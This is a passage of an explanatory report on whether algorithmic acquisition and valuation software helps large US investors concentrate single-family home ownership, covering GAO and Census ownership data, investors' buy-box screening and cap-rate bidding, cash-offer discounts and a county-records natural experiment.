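# Algorithmic matching and the concentration of land and housing ownership

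## Who owns houses and land, and how concentration is measured

About thirty companies in the United States each own more than a thousand single-family rental houses. They use software to search listings, estimate what a house is worth, decide what to offer and later set the rent. Algorithmic matching loosely refers to the early part of that work, in which a program finds properties that meet an investor's requirements. A household looking for a home usually has a listings site, an agent and a mortgage. If the software gives companies a lasting advantage over such households, ownership of homes and the land under them could become more concentrated.

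Most American houses belong to the people who live in them. The Congressional Research Service's *Institutional Investors and Single-Family Housing* (2026) reports that owners lived in about 84% of the 91.2 million occupied one-unit homes in 2024 and tenants in the other 16%, nearly the same split as in 2010. Small landlords own most of the rented houses. The Census Bureau's 2024 survey of rental owners found 15.7 million one-unit rentals, three-quarters of which belonged to owners with ten or fewer.

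In this report, an institutional investor is a company that owns many single-family rentals, which are houses for one household that the owner rents out. There is no agreed minimum number of houses. The largest investors are Invitation Homes, with about 86,000 houses; the fund manager Pretium Partners, with 82,000; Blackstone, with 63,600; American Homes 4 Rent, with 61,000; and Amherst, with 50,000. Farmland and other open land have their own large owners, and statisticians measure this land in acres rather than dwellings, so percentages for houses do not apply to it.

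### How companies came to own single-family houses

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, large investors mostly avoided houses, because 200 houses had to be bought one at a time and maintained across a city, while 200 flats in one block could be bought together and shared a roof. In *Rental Housing* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed 74 studies and traced what changed. Just before the crisis, investors owned about 10 million single-family rentals, and most of those investors owned ten or fewer. Even at the end of 2011, no investor owned more than 1,000.

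Some 3.8 million households lost their homes to foreclosure. Local auctions began to sell large numbers of these houses on a single day, mostly to cash buyers. That favoured companies that could raise money from private equity funds, from the stock and bond markets, or by selling securities backed by future rents. Households found it harder to borrow because lenders were tightening their standards. The average borrower's credit score on a new mortgage was 719 in 2007 and has stayed above 750 since 2012. The government helped investors a little through Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that guarantees mortgages. Fannie Mae sold foreclosed houses in bulk to investors who agreed to rent them out, but it sold only 1,800 or 2,500 this way (GAO gives both figures). By 2015 these companies owned between 170,000 and 300,000 houses, so the auctions and other purchases must have supplied nearly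 all of the growth.

American Homes 4 Rent told its shareholders in 2018 that large-scale investment had not come sooner mainly because it was difficult to buy and manage many separate houses efficiently. Digital platforms made it cheaper to find houses that met a company's criteria, and online portals let tenants apply, pay and request repairs without a local office. GAO lists both capital and technology as factors in the growth but does not estimate how much each contributed. Ready cash seems enough to explain who won the auctions when mortgages were scarce, but software better explains how one company could then manage tens of thousands of scattered houses.

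When foreclosures became scarce, the companies turned to buying houses one at a time through brokers and the Multiple Listing Service, the shared database in which estate agents post homes for sale. They also merged with each other, and by 2017 the five largest investors of 2013 had become two firms. Such mergers concentrate ownership without moving any houses from households to investors. More recently, investors have commissioned whole estates of houses to rent out. An industry representative told GAO that this adds rental homes without affecting would-be owners. Officials at the Federal Housing Finance Agency disagreed, because a builder could have sold the same houses to people who would live in them.

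### Why the same houses give different percentages

Concentration of ownership is the share of homes or land in a stated area that the largest owners hold. As a fraction it is simple:

share = (homes held by owners above a size threshold) ÷ (all homes in the chosen stock)

An ownership share depends on which owners are counted and which homes they are measured against. GAO reported that in June 2022, 32 investors with more than 1,000 houses each held nearly 450,000 in total, or about 3% of all single-family rentals in the country. The five largest held about 300,000, or nearly 2%. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Investment in Single Family Housing* (2026) divides the same 450,000 by all 82 million single-family homes, both owner-occupied and rented, and gets 0.55%. In *Will Regulating Large Institutional Investors Actually Make Housing More Affordable* (2026), Laurie Goodman of the Urban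 Institute, a research organisation whose data GAO used, likewise compares 3% of rentals with less than 0.5% of the whole stock. The share of rentals is the right figure for a tenant asking who the landlords are, and the share of all homes is the right one for a buyer asking who owns the neighbourhood's houses.

Writers often misstate the total that an ownership percentage refers to. GAO's blog post *Congress Curbs Institutional Investors' Ownership of Single-family Homes* (2026) says institutional investors own about 3% of "single-family homes", but the agency's own report says 3% of single-family rentals. The blog's version would mean that these companies own some 2.7 million houses, six times the number that anyone has counted. The Real Deal's *Real estate investor home purchases drop in Q1 2026* (2026) says owners of 1,000 or more homes hold 2.2% of "the housing stock", while BatchData's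 *Liquidity Report* (2026) lists 338,000 of the roughly 16 million houses that investors own, which is about 2% of a much smaller total.

Lowering the threshold for a large owner from 1,000 houses to 350, the line Congress chose for its 2026 housing act, also raises large owners' national share of single-family rentals from about 3% to about 5%, according to an estimate by the consultancy John Burns that the Congressional Research Service cites. Some published figures conflict. The Census survey attributes less than 2% of one-unit rentals to owners of more than 100, but that group includes everyone with more than 1,000, so its share should be at least as large as theirs. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because the survey relies on what owners report, and the owners of nearly a tenth of the units did not disclose their other holdings.

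Company ownership can also hide who owns a property. In the same survey, individuals own 59.6% of single-family rental properties, limited liability companies and partnerships 20.6%, and corporations and real estate investment trusts (property companies that pay out nearly all their income to shareholders) only 1.8%, according to CRE Daily's *Single-Family Rental Ownership Remains Individual-Led*. A limited liability company may belong to a couple with two houses or to a firm with fifty thousand. In *Towards a Methodology for Measuring Rental Property Ownership in the United States*, Kestelman, Diamond and colleagues (2026) try to identify the owners behind these companies by linking deeds to tax filings, the Census Bureau's business register and stock-market disclosures. They still find that individual landlords own a large majority of rental units in 11 large metropolitan areas. They also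 find that the usual shortcut, which treats all properties with one mailing address as one portfolio, makes some portfolios look too small and others too large.

Investors' share of house purchases can also be confused with their share of ownership. Claims that investors take a fifth or a third of all houses refer to purchases over some period, by investors of every size. The data firm Cotality counts anyone with three or more properties as an investor and puts their share of purchases at about 30% in December 2025. Owners of at least 1,000 houses made about 3% of purchases in Cotality's figures. Redfin, a property brokerage, identifies investors by words such as "LLC" or "Trust" on the deed and puts their share at 19% for the first quarter of 2026, probably including some families who buy through a trust. The listings company Realtor.com uses a narrower definition and puts the share at 11.3%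 for 2025, according to HousingWire's *Realtor.com report finds investors bought 534K homes in 2025* (2026). Purchase figures also leave out sales, so they don't show whether a company is adding to its holdings or selling as many houses as it buys.

### Six metropolitan areas, 2018 to 2024

Institutional ownership of houses is concentrated in a few places, which national averages obscure. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2026) used seven years of county assessors' records to track ownership in six metropolitan areas. It defined institutional investors narrowly, as owners of 5,000 or more single-family homes nationwide with homes in at least five metropolitan areas. GAO used software to group similar owner names and mailing addresses, then checked the groups against a sample. The method identified 97.5% of the investors' houses and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others. GAO rounded its percentages down.

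| Metropolitan area | Homes held, 2018 | Homes held, 2023 | Homes held, 2024 | Growth, 2018–2024 | Share of single-family rentals, 2018 and 2024 | Share of all single-family homes, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 11,530 | 30,850 | 32,010 | 177% | 4%, 13% | 2% |
| Dallas | 13,960 | 29,520 | 29,980 | 114% | 4%, 9% | 1% |
| Jacksonville | 6,090 | 17,250 | 17,730 | 191% | 7%, 22% | 3% |
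| Nashville | 5,630 | 13,450 | 13,810 | 145% | 6%, 13% | 2% |
| Cincinnati | 3,950 | 7,320 | 6,970 | 76% | 4%, 8% | about 1% |
| Seattle | 4,500 | 6,430 | 6,310 | 40% | 2%, 4% | under 1% |

The largest landlords held from 4% to 22% of single-family rentals, and from less than 1% to 3% of all single-family homes. In Jacksonville, their share of rentals tripled in six years to more than a fifth, but they still owned only about 3% of all single-family homes.

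GAO's ownership counts for 2024 fell only in Cincinnati and Seattle and rose in the other four metro areas, although its report states that "ownership declined in all six metro areas" that year. The web summary of the report gives a more plausible version, that the year-to-year increases declined. Portfolios in Phoenix grew by about 7,800 houses in 2023 and by fewer than 1,200 in 2024, while growth in Dallas fell from 2,800 to under 500.

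Software is an unlikely cause of that, since the companies' programs presumably did not get worse in 2024. Higher borrowing costs are more likely. The average rate on a 30-year mortgage rose from 2.65% in January 2021 to 7.79% in October 2023, in the series that GAO reproduced in 2024. Companies borrow on different terms, but rates in general were rising. The retreat has continued. BatchData counts nine consecutive quarters, up to the start of 2026, in which the largest owners sold more houses than they bought. Their for-sale listings rose from about 4,100 in February 2026 to more than 9,400 in July, according to The Real Deal's *Wall Street landlords flip to sellers after housing law passage* (2026), though not every listing ends in a sale. In October, Realtor.com's *Small Investors Take Over as Institutional Buyers Retreat* (2026) described smaller investors taking the large buyers' place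 during the first half of the year.

GAO's breakdown implies that, excluding houses they already held in 2018, the companies bought roughly half of their houses from owner-occupiers, ranging from about 44% in Seattle to 56% in Nashville. The rest came from smaller investors, owners of second homes and builders. The companies sold at most 8% of their holdings in any year in any area. Owner-occupiers bought an average of 64% of the houses the companies sold in Nashville and 38% in Seattle.

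The share rises again when it is measured over a smaller area. In Cincinnati, Jacksonville, Nashville and Seattle, between about 30% and 50% of the investors' houses were in five zip codes. A metropolitan average can therefore hide districts where renters have only a few landlords to choose from. However, GAO combined all the large investors, so Jacksonville's 22% is the joint share of several companies, and any single landlord's share may be much smaller. GAO also chose the six areas for variety, and they are not nationally representative.

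GAO's 2024 report covers 20 metropolitan areas as of 2022. Investors with more than 1,000 houses held 25.0% of single-family rentals in Atlanta, 20.5% in Jacksonville, 18.3% in Charlotte and 15.3% in Tampa, against 10.7% across all 20. These shares are probably a little high because the count of investors' houses includes empty ones, while the total count of rentals excludes them and is a year older.

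Combining the two GAO reports into one series would be a mistake. Seattle's share for 2022 is 9.1% in the 2024 report and 3% in the 2026 report, which the later report's stricter threshold might explain. But the 2026 report also has more investor-owned houses for that year in Cincinnati (7,690 against 5,790) and Nashville (12,180 against 10,560). A stricter threshold cannot raise the count, so the underlying methods must differ. It is safer to use the 2026 report for trends and the 2024 report for comparisons between cities.

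### When software would concentrate ownership

Large owners grew quickly while they were using software, but that alone does not mean software caused the growth. Software can concentrate ownership only if it gives large buyers a gain, individuals cannot get the same gain, and competition among buyers does not pass the gain to sellers.

Suppose a family and an investor would each pay at most $300,000 for a certain house. The investor then adopts software that finds suitable houses sooner and lowers the cost of managing them, so the house becomes worth $312,000 to the investor. The gain is $12,000 if the software is right, but if it overlooks a bad foundation, the investor will only be more confident about a poor purchase.

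If the family can get similar help from a cheap app, or a landlord with three houses can rent the same program by the month, the investor's lead in finding and pricing houses shrinks or disappears. Other savings are harder to copy. One study in GAO's 2024 review found that large landlords want to own many houses close together in a market, because that makes buying, letting and maintenance cheaper. An app can't give a family this saving, which comes from the number of houses nearby at least as much as from the software.

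Finally, suppose that three investors have the same program. Each will bid up to about $312,000, so the price rises most of the way to that figure and the seller gets the gain. The family still loses the house, so some homes move from households to companies. But the winning company makes no extra profit to put into the next house and has no advantage over its rivals. The likely result is a limited, one-off shift towards investors as a group. Ownership can keep concentrating in a few firms only if those firms keep at least part of the gain.

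Cheap capital can meet all three conditions without any software. If the company could borrow more cheaply than before, the house might also be worth $312,000 to it, and the sale would look the same in the county records. Useful evidence therefore comes from comparisons in which either funding or the use of algorithms varies while the other stays the same, for example among companies with similar funding that rely on algorithms to different degrees.

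## How a large investor finds, values and bids for a house

A large investor's programs discard unsuitable listings and calculate the most the company should pay for each remaining one. An employee then checks the result and sends an offer. Most public descriptions of these systems come from companies that use or sell them, which have reason to make them sound fast and accurate.

### From a new listing to an offer

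The most detailed description is Tully's (2019) Fortune article on Amherst, *Meet the A.I. Landlord That's Building a Single-Family-Home Empire*, which relied largely on the company's own figures. Amherst had about 16,000 houses at the time and has about 50,000 now. Employees chose the areas, and software selected houses within them. Joe Negri, who led the search for new markets, would live in a hotel for a month and drive around a city's neighbourhoods looking for signs of steady work. Cars in driveways at mid-morning counted heavily against a neighbourhood. By 2019 Amherst was buying in about 1,000 zip codes across 30 metropolitan areas.

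Suppose a three-bedroom, two-bathroom house of 1,800 square feet comes up for sale in one of those zip codes at $205,000. The investor's program receives the address, size, asking price and photographs from the listing, and can match the address to county records of the building's age, tax assessment and earlier sales. The software flags the house only if it fits the buy box, a set of criteria such as place, size, age, price and expected yield. On its website, Invitation Homes describes its ideal house in most markets as having three bedrooms, two bathrooms, attached parking and 1,700 to 2,400 square feet, so the example would probably pass. Amherst's program, Explorer, flagged about 1,400 new listings a day that were in the right places and price range.

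Explorer then estimated repair costs from what Amherst had spent on nearby houses of similar age and size. The estimate for an older house might include new heating and cooling equipment, and a roof if the photographs showed wear, a judgment that staff helped make. Amherst spent an average of $28,000 per house on repairs, and Negri said that actual costs averaged within 5% of the estimates. If he meant total costs, the estimates for individual houses could have been off by much more, because overruns on some would offset savings on others.

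To estimate the rent, the program found three rented houses within two miles that were similar to the new listing in age, size and number of rooms. It subtracted taxes, maintenance and other expenses from the estimated rent and divided the remainder by the full cost of the house, including repairs. If the result met Amherst's target, which the magazine put at between 5% and 6%, the team made a cash offer within 12 hours of the house being listed. About a fifth of each day's listings qualified, and sellers accepted about one offer in ten. Inspectors visited only after a seller accepted, while Amherst could still withdraw, and Amherst ended the deal if they found a problem such as a cracked foundation.

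Amherst therefore screened about 50 listings and made about ten offers for each house it put under contract. A dozen buying specialists handled this work. If one person needed an hour to estimate the repairs, rent and yield for a listing, 1,400 listings would occupy 175 people for an eight-hour day. Screening with so little labor also lets a company make nine failed offers for each one that succeeds, while a family with one deposit and a few free weekends can't bid on ten houses at once.

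Other large owners have similar systems. Fields's *Big Capital, Precision Technologies, and Structural Power in the US Housing Market* (2023) describes a program named Triad at the landlord Tricon that screens a million homes a year and completes the estimates for each in under five minutes. Invitation Homes had run more than a million houses through its own program, AcquisitionIQ, while building a portfolio of over 80,000. Some companies' inspectors enter defects on a phone or tablet during a walk-through, so that the repair estimate feeds directly into the bid. These figures don't measure accuracy, on which Invitation Homes' *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 states only that the company believes its large portfolio and many past purchases help it predict the net yield of the next house.

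Invitation Homes now does much less of this kind of buying. It mainly buys newly built houses from builders and uses the Multiple Listing Service "on a more limited basis". According to American Homes 4 Rent's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company has bought few houses through brokers in recent years and has built more than 14,000 of its own since 2017. Its data analysts now help choose land to build on. These companies are two of the largest owners, but smaller investors may still depend on making cash bids on publicly listed houses.

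### How valuation models work

Investors estimate what a house would sell for with an automated valuation model, a statistical model that uses records of the property's features and of past sales. Engler and Brown (2023), in *AI in Property Valuation*, trace the idea to the 1920s and its growing commercial use to the late 1980s. The models draw on deeds, land boundaries, tax assessments, mortgages, foreclosures, neighbourhood statistics and whatever sellers disclose. One large provider claims to have 4.5 billion records covering 99.9% of American properties. Zillow's free published estimates come from the same general kind of model.

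The simplest version is a regression, which puts a fixed price on each feature:

price = a + (b × floor area) + (c × bathrooms) − (d × age) + neighbourhood value + error

A computer chooses a, b, c, d and a value for each neighbourhood to minimise the sum of the squared errors on past sales. If b is $90, an extra 200 square feet adds $18,000 to every estimate. This makes the model easy to interpret but rigid. A second bathroom adds a lot to a house's value and a fifth adds very little, but the formula gives both the same value unless an analyst adds an exception.

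Gradient-boosted trees are more flexible. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a house has more than 2,000 square feet and whether it is older than 30 years. The method starts with the same guess for every house, perhaps the average price of $250,000. If the larger houses sold for $40,000 more than that on average, the first tree separates large houses from small ones and corrects each group's estimate by a fraction of its error. If the fraction is one-tenth, the estimate for a large house rises to $254,000. The program then builds a second tree to predict the remaining errors, and repeats the process hundreds of times. Because later questions in a tree can depend on earlier answers, the model can value a second bathroom differently in a small old house and a large new one. The drawbacks are that no single number gives the value of a bathroom, and that a model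 with too many trees will reproduce accidents in the past sales as if they were patterns.

Engler and Brown write that providers have since begun to combine many models and to use image recognition to look for water damage or a worn roof in photographs.

Analysts measure accuracy on sales that they left out when building the model. For each one they calculate

percentage error = |estimate − sale price| ÷ sale price

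If a model values the example house at $216,000 and it sells for $200,000, the error is 8%. The usual summary of a model's accuracy is its median error, and half of its estimates have a smaller error than this. A median error of 4% on houses worth $200,000 means half of the estimates are within $8,000 of the sale price, but the rest could be off by $9,000 or $60,000. An investor also needs to know what share of estimates are far off, and whether they are too high or too low, because it tends to win the houses its model has overvalued. A model will look more accurate in tests if it uses the asking price as an input, since an agent who has been inside the house has usually helped set that price.

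Valuation models do worst where a house's important features are missing from the records, badly recorded or hard to put into numbers, so a converted barn or a house with an undeclared extension would probably be difficult to value. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (2025), the economist Lindsey Raymond's study of what happened when southern counties digitised their housing records, gives the examples of bathroom tiling, sunlight in a yard and neighbourhood noise, all of which a buyer can judge by visiting. Raymond trained gradient-boosted trees on the recorded data to score how predictable each house's price was. According to Engler and Brown, errors can also be larger in majority-Black and lower-income neighbourhoods, though human appraisers have the same problem to a greater degree, and the models overvalue homes in communities of colour about as often as they undervalue them.

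The kind of house that Invitation Homes describes as ideal on its website is close to the easiest to price. A three-bedroom house on an estate of similar houses has plenty of recent sales to compare it with. Such houses also cost less to maintain and suit families who rent, so it is hard to know how far companies choose them because their models work well on them.

### The most an investor will pay

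A valuation model estimates what other people would pay for the house. A landlord's own limit comes from the rent:

maximum bid = net operating income ÷ capitalisation rate

Net operating income is a year's rent minus the costs of running the property, before any loan payments. The capitalisation rate is the yearly yield the investor requires on the price. Suppose the example house would let for $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. Taxes, insurance, maintenance, management and empty months take 40% of that, which leaves $14,400. An investor who requires 6% can pay up to $14,400 ÷ 0.06 = $240,000.

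This limit covers everything the investor spends before a tenant moves in. If the house needs $28,000 in repairs, the highest sensible offer is $212,000. At the asking price of $205,000, the total cost would be $233,000 and the yield about 6.2%, so the house qualifies. Amherst's test uses the same formula but starts from the price and checks the yield. TechEquity Collaborative's *Sold to the Highest Bidder* (2022), a report by an advocacy group that opposes much corporate buying, describes landlords' software that starts from a target yield and calculates the price.

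The required yield depends on the investor's cost of capital and on how fast it expects rent to grow. If net income grows at a steady rate g each year and the investor wants a total return of r, the present value of all future income is next year's income divided by (r − g). An investor who wants 8% a year and expects 2% growth can therefore accept a capitalisation rate of 6%. If borrowing becomes cheaper and the investor's target return falls to 7.5%, the capitalisation rate falls to 5.5%.

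Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters for the example house, before repairs.

| Change | Net operating income | Capitalisation rate | Maximum bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14,400 | 6% | $240,000 |
| Rent is 5% higher, at $2,100 a month | $15,120 | 6% | $252,000 |
| Running costs fall from 40% to 38% of rent | $14,880 | 6% | $248,000 |
| Cheaper money lowers the required yield | $14,400 | 5.5% | $261,800 |
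| Dearer money raises the required yield | $14,400 | 7% | $205,700 |

Changing the required yield by half a percentage point moves the bid by nearly $22,000, slightly more than the rent and cost improvements would add combined. Software would have to raise rents or cut running costs considerably to match the effect of a modest change in the cost of capital.

More accurate rent predictions lead an investor to bid more for some houses and less for others, but the average house is worth the same as before. The investor gains by choosing houses that sellers have underpriced. Software that cuts maintenance costs, by contrast, makes every house worth more to its owner.

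The formula also explains why these companies avoid expensive cities. If a $600,000 house rents for $3,000 a month and costs again take 40% of the rent, it is worth only $360,000 to an investor who requires a 6% yield. Amherst's average total cost per house in 2019 ranged from $140,000 in Memphis to $208,000 in Dallas, while the median existing home nationwide cost $267,300. Its chief executive, Sean Dobson, told Tully that Amherst could not make the rents profitable if home prices outpaced incomes. A family buying a home to live in doesn't need that yield, so it can outbid the investor if its income and lender allow.

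Repair costs, by contrast, favour the investor. Amherst estimated that repairs costing it $28,000 would cost an ordinary buyer at least $44,000. It paid $1,850 for a set of four kitchen appliances that would have cost about $3,000 in a shop. If a family and the investor both valued the finished house at $240,000, the family could bid at most $196,000, which is $16,000 less than the investor could. That gap comes from buying materials and labour in bulk, which a company could do without any valuation software.

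### How search costs fall as purchases rise

An investor pays for data, software and analysts before it buys anything, and the bill doesn't grow much with each house:

search cost per house = (fixed yearly cost ÷ houses bought) + cost of handling one house

Suppose the fixed cost is $3 million a year. An investor that buys ten houses a year spends $300,000 on each, on top of the price of the house. At 100 houses the figure is $30,000, and at 1,000 it is $3,000. Amherst was adding about 1,000 houses a month in 2019, and at that pace the fixed cost would be $250 a house. An investor that grows from 1,000 purchases a year to 12,000 therefore saves only another $2,750 a house, little more than 1% of the price in the example. Fixed costs keep out someone who buys a dozen houses, but they give the very largest companies only a small advantage over other large companies.

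Suppliers reduce even that edge by spreading the fixed cost over many customers. HouseCanary's *Acquisition explorer* offers investors several buy boxes at once, a live feed of listings, estimates of value and rent, and a brokerage to make the purchase. Entera's *Buy, Sell, and Operate Single-Family Homes at Scale* advertises more than 350,000 homes in 34 markets, estimates of renovation costs and capitalisation rates, and professional negotiators. Both are sales pages, and neither gives error rates. But an investor with a few hundred houses can evidently hire most of the pipeline that Amherst built for itself.

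The work needs little equipment. Fields gives the example of A.J. Steigman, a broker in Florida who used a $20,000 laptop and his own software to find and price houses in the Atlanta area, 600 miles away. During 2021 he bought or leased more than 300 of them, worth over $86 million, with money from his clients, who were all institutional investors.

### Why sellers accept less from cash buyers

Amherst made its offers in cash. Sellers often choose a smaller cash offer over a larger one that depends on a loan, because that sale may fail if the lender refuses the loan or an appraiser values the house below the agreed price. The seller then has to find another buyer, possibly at a lower price.

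Reher and Valkanov (2024), in *The Mortgage-Cash Premium Puzzle*, estimated how much less sellers accept from cash buyers. Cash buyers made 35% of American home purchases between 1980 and 2017 and paid about 30% less on average, but much of that gap could arise because they choose cheaper houses. Reher and Valkanov therefore compared sales of the same house at different times, some with a mortgage and some without, adjusting for its features and for prices in its zip code that month. Buyers with mortgages paid 11.7% more. Other methods gave estimates between 8.6% and 16.9%. The lowest came from data on offers, including rejected ones, which the brokerage Redfin analysed for them. This analysis adjusted for cash buyers who pick desperate sellers or negotiate better, and they treat the result as a lower bound. At a premium of 11%, a seller would be as happy with $500,000 in cash as with $555,000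 from a buyer who needs a loan.

The risk of a failed sale seems too small to explain the discount that sellers give cash buyers. If 6% of mortgaged sales fail and each failure costs the seller 10% of the price, the seller needs only about 0.6% more from a mortgaged buyer. A fuller model that includes the seller's own debts, delays and the chance of further offers gives 3% for an average seller, or 7% when the researchers averaged over the wide range of sellers' circumstances. To investigate the remaining gap, they surveyed 3,400 homeowners. When the survey stated the chance of failure, respondents asked for about as much extra as the model predicts. When it left the chance vague, as it is in a real sale, they asked for much more. Sellers therefore seem to give up more money for the certainty of a cash sale than the risk justifies.

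Han and Hong (2024), in *Cash is king*, found a much smaller effect. In Los Angeles, cash buyers paid between 2% and 3.9% less than comparable buyers with mortgages and completed about 29% sooner. The discount shrank in booms, when a seller whose deal collapses can quickly find another buyer. Reher and Valkanov write that their estimate agrees with an earlier version of this study once they allow for the different samples. But location alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Han and Hong found similar discounts across the 100 largest cities. Either estimate could be the less accurate one, since both studies have to infer what a different kind of buyer would have paid for the same house.

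To match $212,000 in cash for the example house, a family with a mortgage would need to offer between $216,000 and $221,000 on Han and Hong's estimates, and about $235,000 on Reher and Valkanov's. Even the smaller gap could decide a close contest. Anyone who can pay cash has this advantage, including a retired couple who have sold a larger house. When Reher and Valkanov left out purchases involving institutions, the premium paid by buyers with mortgages was still 11.2%. Han and Hong found about the same cash discount for institutional buyers as for others. These results suggest that software explains little of the discount, although it does help an investor make a cash offer on the first day.

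Large buyers can also take risks that a household can't. A $30,000 foundation repair is an ordinary business expense for a landlord with 16,000 houses, but it could use up a family's savings. *Institutional Investors Outbid Individual Homebuyers* (2023), from the US housing department, reports that institutional investors sometimes skip appraisals and may be more willing to waive inspections, which appeals to sellers of houses in poor repair. Amherst did inspect, but only after the seller had accepted its offer.

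### What the money costs each side

An investor that makes an all-cash offer has usually raised the money beforehand, from shareholders or lenders, so that no loan depends on that particular house. The company can then borrow against hundreds of houses together. In July 2024 the rating agency KBRA (2024) described a five-year, fixed-rate loan to Tricon of $550.5 million, secured by 2,223 houses, or about $248,000 a house. Tricon would pay only interest until the loan fell due. Invitation Homes had sold the first bond of this type in 2013, raising about $500 million against 3,207 houses, according to TechEquity Collaborative. In 2017 Fannie Mae backed a $1 billion loan to the same company, then announced after a backlash that it would stop supporting large landlords. American Homes 4 Rent raises money by issuing shares and by borrowing without pledging particular houses.

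This money is not clearly cheaper than a mortgage, though critics often suggest it is. An American household can usually fix its interest rate for 30 years in a mortgage market backed by public subsidies, while Tricon has to repay or refinance after five. Money from shareholders can also be expensive. Amherst's rental funds had earned their investors average annual returns in the mid-teens, and new investors presumably hoped for something similar. Large companies clearly have access to large sums they can spend immediately, whereas a household borrows for one purchase, has to qualify on its own income, and needs a deposit.

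Higher interest rates hurt both investors and individual buyers, though not equally. HUD noted that rising rates had slowed investors' purchases without reducing their share of the market, and suggested that individual buyers were less able to cope. Fortune (2024) similarly linked the earlier buying boom to low interest rates and easy capital, and said the market had frozen for both households and institutions in 2023. CoStar (2026) reported that in early 2026 Invitation Homes planned to spend about $350 million on houses during the year, partly through joint ventures, and to sell $550 million worth to help pay for share buybacks. In the worked example, raising the required yield from 6% to 7% cuts the maximum bid by about $34,000, a reduction few sellers would accept.

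### Houses that households never see

Large investors buy some houses that are never publicly listed, so families have no chance to bid on them. Some of these houses have come from instant buyers, companies that make quick algorithmic offers for houses and resell them. Invitation Homes mentions buying from them. When Zillow closed its instant-buying business in late 2021, it had about 18,000 homes left, and Pretium agreed to buy more than 3,000 of them in bulk. Fields argues that such deals keep houses off the open market and worsen the shortage of homes for sale. Landlords also buy portfolios from one another and batches of new houses from builders.

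It is much less clear how often ordinary owners, or their agents, offer a single house to a large investor before listing it publicly. Entera advertises "off-market" homes to its customers but does not explain on the same page where they come from. In a May 2025 letter, Senator Ossoff's office (2025) asked Tricon whether it received early access to listings in Georgia. The question reflects a suspicion and is not evidence that Tricon does.

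Pretium's purchase depended mostly on money. Zillow wanted to sell thousands of houses quickly, and only a buyer with hundreds of millions of dollars could buy them in one transaction. Software would have helped Pretium value 3,000 scattered houses in a short time, but a household with the same program could have afforded only one, and Zillow was not selling them individually.

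## What happened when algorithmic investors entered local markets

A valuation model needs records that a computer can read. Many American counties used to keep theirs on paper or microfilm, so a company that wanted to price houses there had to send someone to the county office. Counties later put these records online, some of them years before others. Raymond's *The Market Effects of Algorithms* uses this difference in timing to study how algorithmic investors affect local housing markets. These investors are companies that buy houses using predictive models rather than human judgment alone.

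### County records as a natural experiment

The study covers 6.7 million sales of single-family houses between 2009 and 2021 in 400 counties of Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee. It excludes foreclosure sales and sales of several properties at once, two ways that large landlords acquired many of their houses.

In the 2000s, a movement for open government and the cost of storing paper led counties to scan their deeds and their tax assessors' descriptions of houses into public databases. Raymond dated the change in each county by interviewing officials and checking old copies of county websites. Raymond's earlier draft, from July 2024, shows the share of counties with online records rising from 40% to 80% by the mid-2010s. Private data firms could not yet supply the same information promptly.

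Comparing places where these companies bought with places where they didn't would be misleading, because the companies look for places where they expect prices to rise. When a county finished digitising depended mostly on other things, such as state law, the budget and software problems. Raymond tested whether features such as education, vacancies and income predicted early digitisation, and found only weak links. Counties with populations one standard deviation above the average were about 15% more likely to digitise early, which was one of the largest links.

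The basic calculation is a difference between two differences:

effect of digitisation = (change in counties that have digitised) − (change over the same years in counties that have not)

Suppose algorithmic investors' share of purchases rises from zero to 2.2% in a county that goes online, and from zero to 0.2% in a county still on paper. The estimated effect is the difference, 2 percentage points. Low interest rates would have helped the companies in both counties, so the comparison removes their effect. The study is unusually useful for separating the effect of software from that of cheap capital, because the same companies, with the same money, faced some houses that their software could price easily and others that it could not.

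The method would fail if a company could use one county's records to price houses in another. To check, Raymond trained a model on each county's sales and tested it there and in another county chosen at random. The average error was about $20,000, or 10% of the sale price, in the model's own county and nearly $80,000, or 39%, in the other.

### Which investors counted as algorithmic

Raymond sorted the investors by hand. She started with companies that bought houses to rent out or resell, removed banks, builders, churches and similar owners, and grouped subsidiaries by name and address. She classified a company as algorithmic if it disclosed that it used automated valuation or acquisition software, or if it employed data scientists to help choose houses. The evidence came from public filings, press reports, company websites and employees' LinkedIn profiles. She classified all other companies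 as human investors.

This identified 35 algorithmic investors, which made about 122,000 purchases. Amherst, Invitation Homes and Progress Residential were among the largest. Human investors made about 615,000 purchases, and owner-occupiers made the remaining 89% of purchases.

Some of the labels are probably wrong because, according to the 2024 draft, Raymond checked only companies with at least 80 purchases and assumed that smaller ones relied on judgment. A landlord with 20 houses who subscribed to a valuation service would count as human. But the two groups did behave differently. Human investors typically bought near home, with 35% of their purchases in the same zip code as the company's headquarters, compared with 3% for algorithmic investors. The average algorithmic investor bought in 86 zip codes and the average human investor in one or two.

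### How much they bought

Algorithmic investors bought almost nothing in a county before it digitised. Their share of all purchases rose by about 1 percentage point in the year of digitisation and by 2.4 points the year after, then settled between 1.6 and 1.9 points above its earlier level. Raymond puts this at about 2% of all home sales and 20% of investors' purchases. Algorithmic investors never entered 45% of the counties.

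A new factory could have brought both investors and modern record-keeping to a county at the same time, so Raymond compared houses within the same neighbourhood. Counties scanned their records in batches over years, so for a while one house's details were online while its neighbour's were still on paper. A factory would make both houses attractive to investors. After a county digitised, the chance that an algorithmic investor bought a house rose by about 1.2 percentage points if its record was online. For houses still on paper, the estimated change was close to zero, and Raymond could rule out an increase of more than 0.14 points.

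Houses whose records were still on paper may not be a perfect comparison. According to the 2024 draft, counties tended to start with recent sales and work backwards, so if a house had not changed hands for decades, its records were likely to be digitised later. Such a house might also be in worse repair. Raymond found that recorded features, including price and age, did little to predict which houses' records a county digitised first, but the records don't show everything about a house's condition.

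### Houses that models price badly

Human investors bought about as many houses after digitisation as before. Raymond's explanation is that people and models make different mistakes:

model's estimate − person's estimate = (value that the records miss) − (person's error)

Suppose a model uses property records to value a house at $200,000, but the smell of a nearby farm reduces the house's true value to $185,000. A visitor notices the smell but also dislikes the wallpaper, and values the house at $175,000. Of the $25,000 gap between the two estimates, $15,000 comes from information missing from the records and $10,000 from the visitor's mistake. Models should do better than people where human mistakes are large and consistent, but worse where the records are poor.

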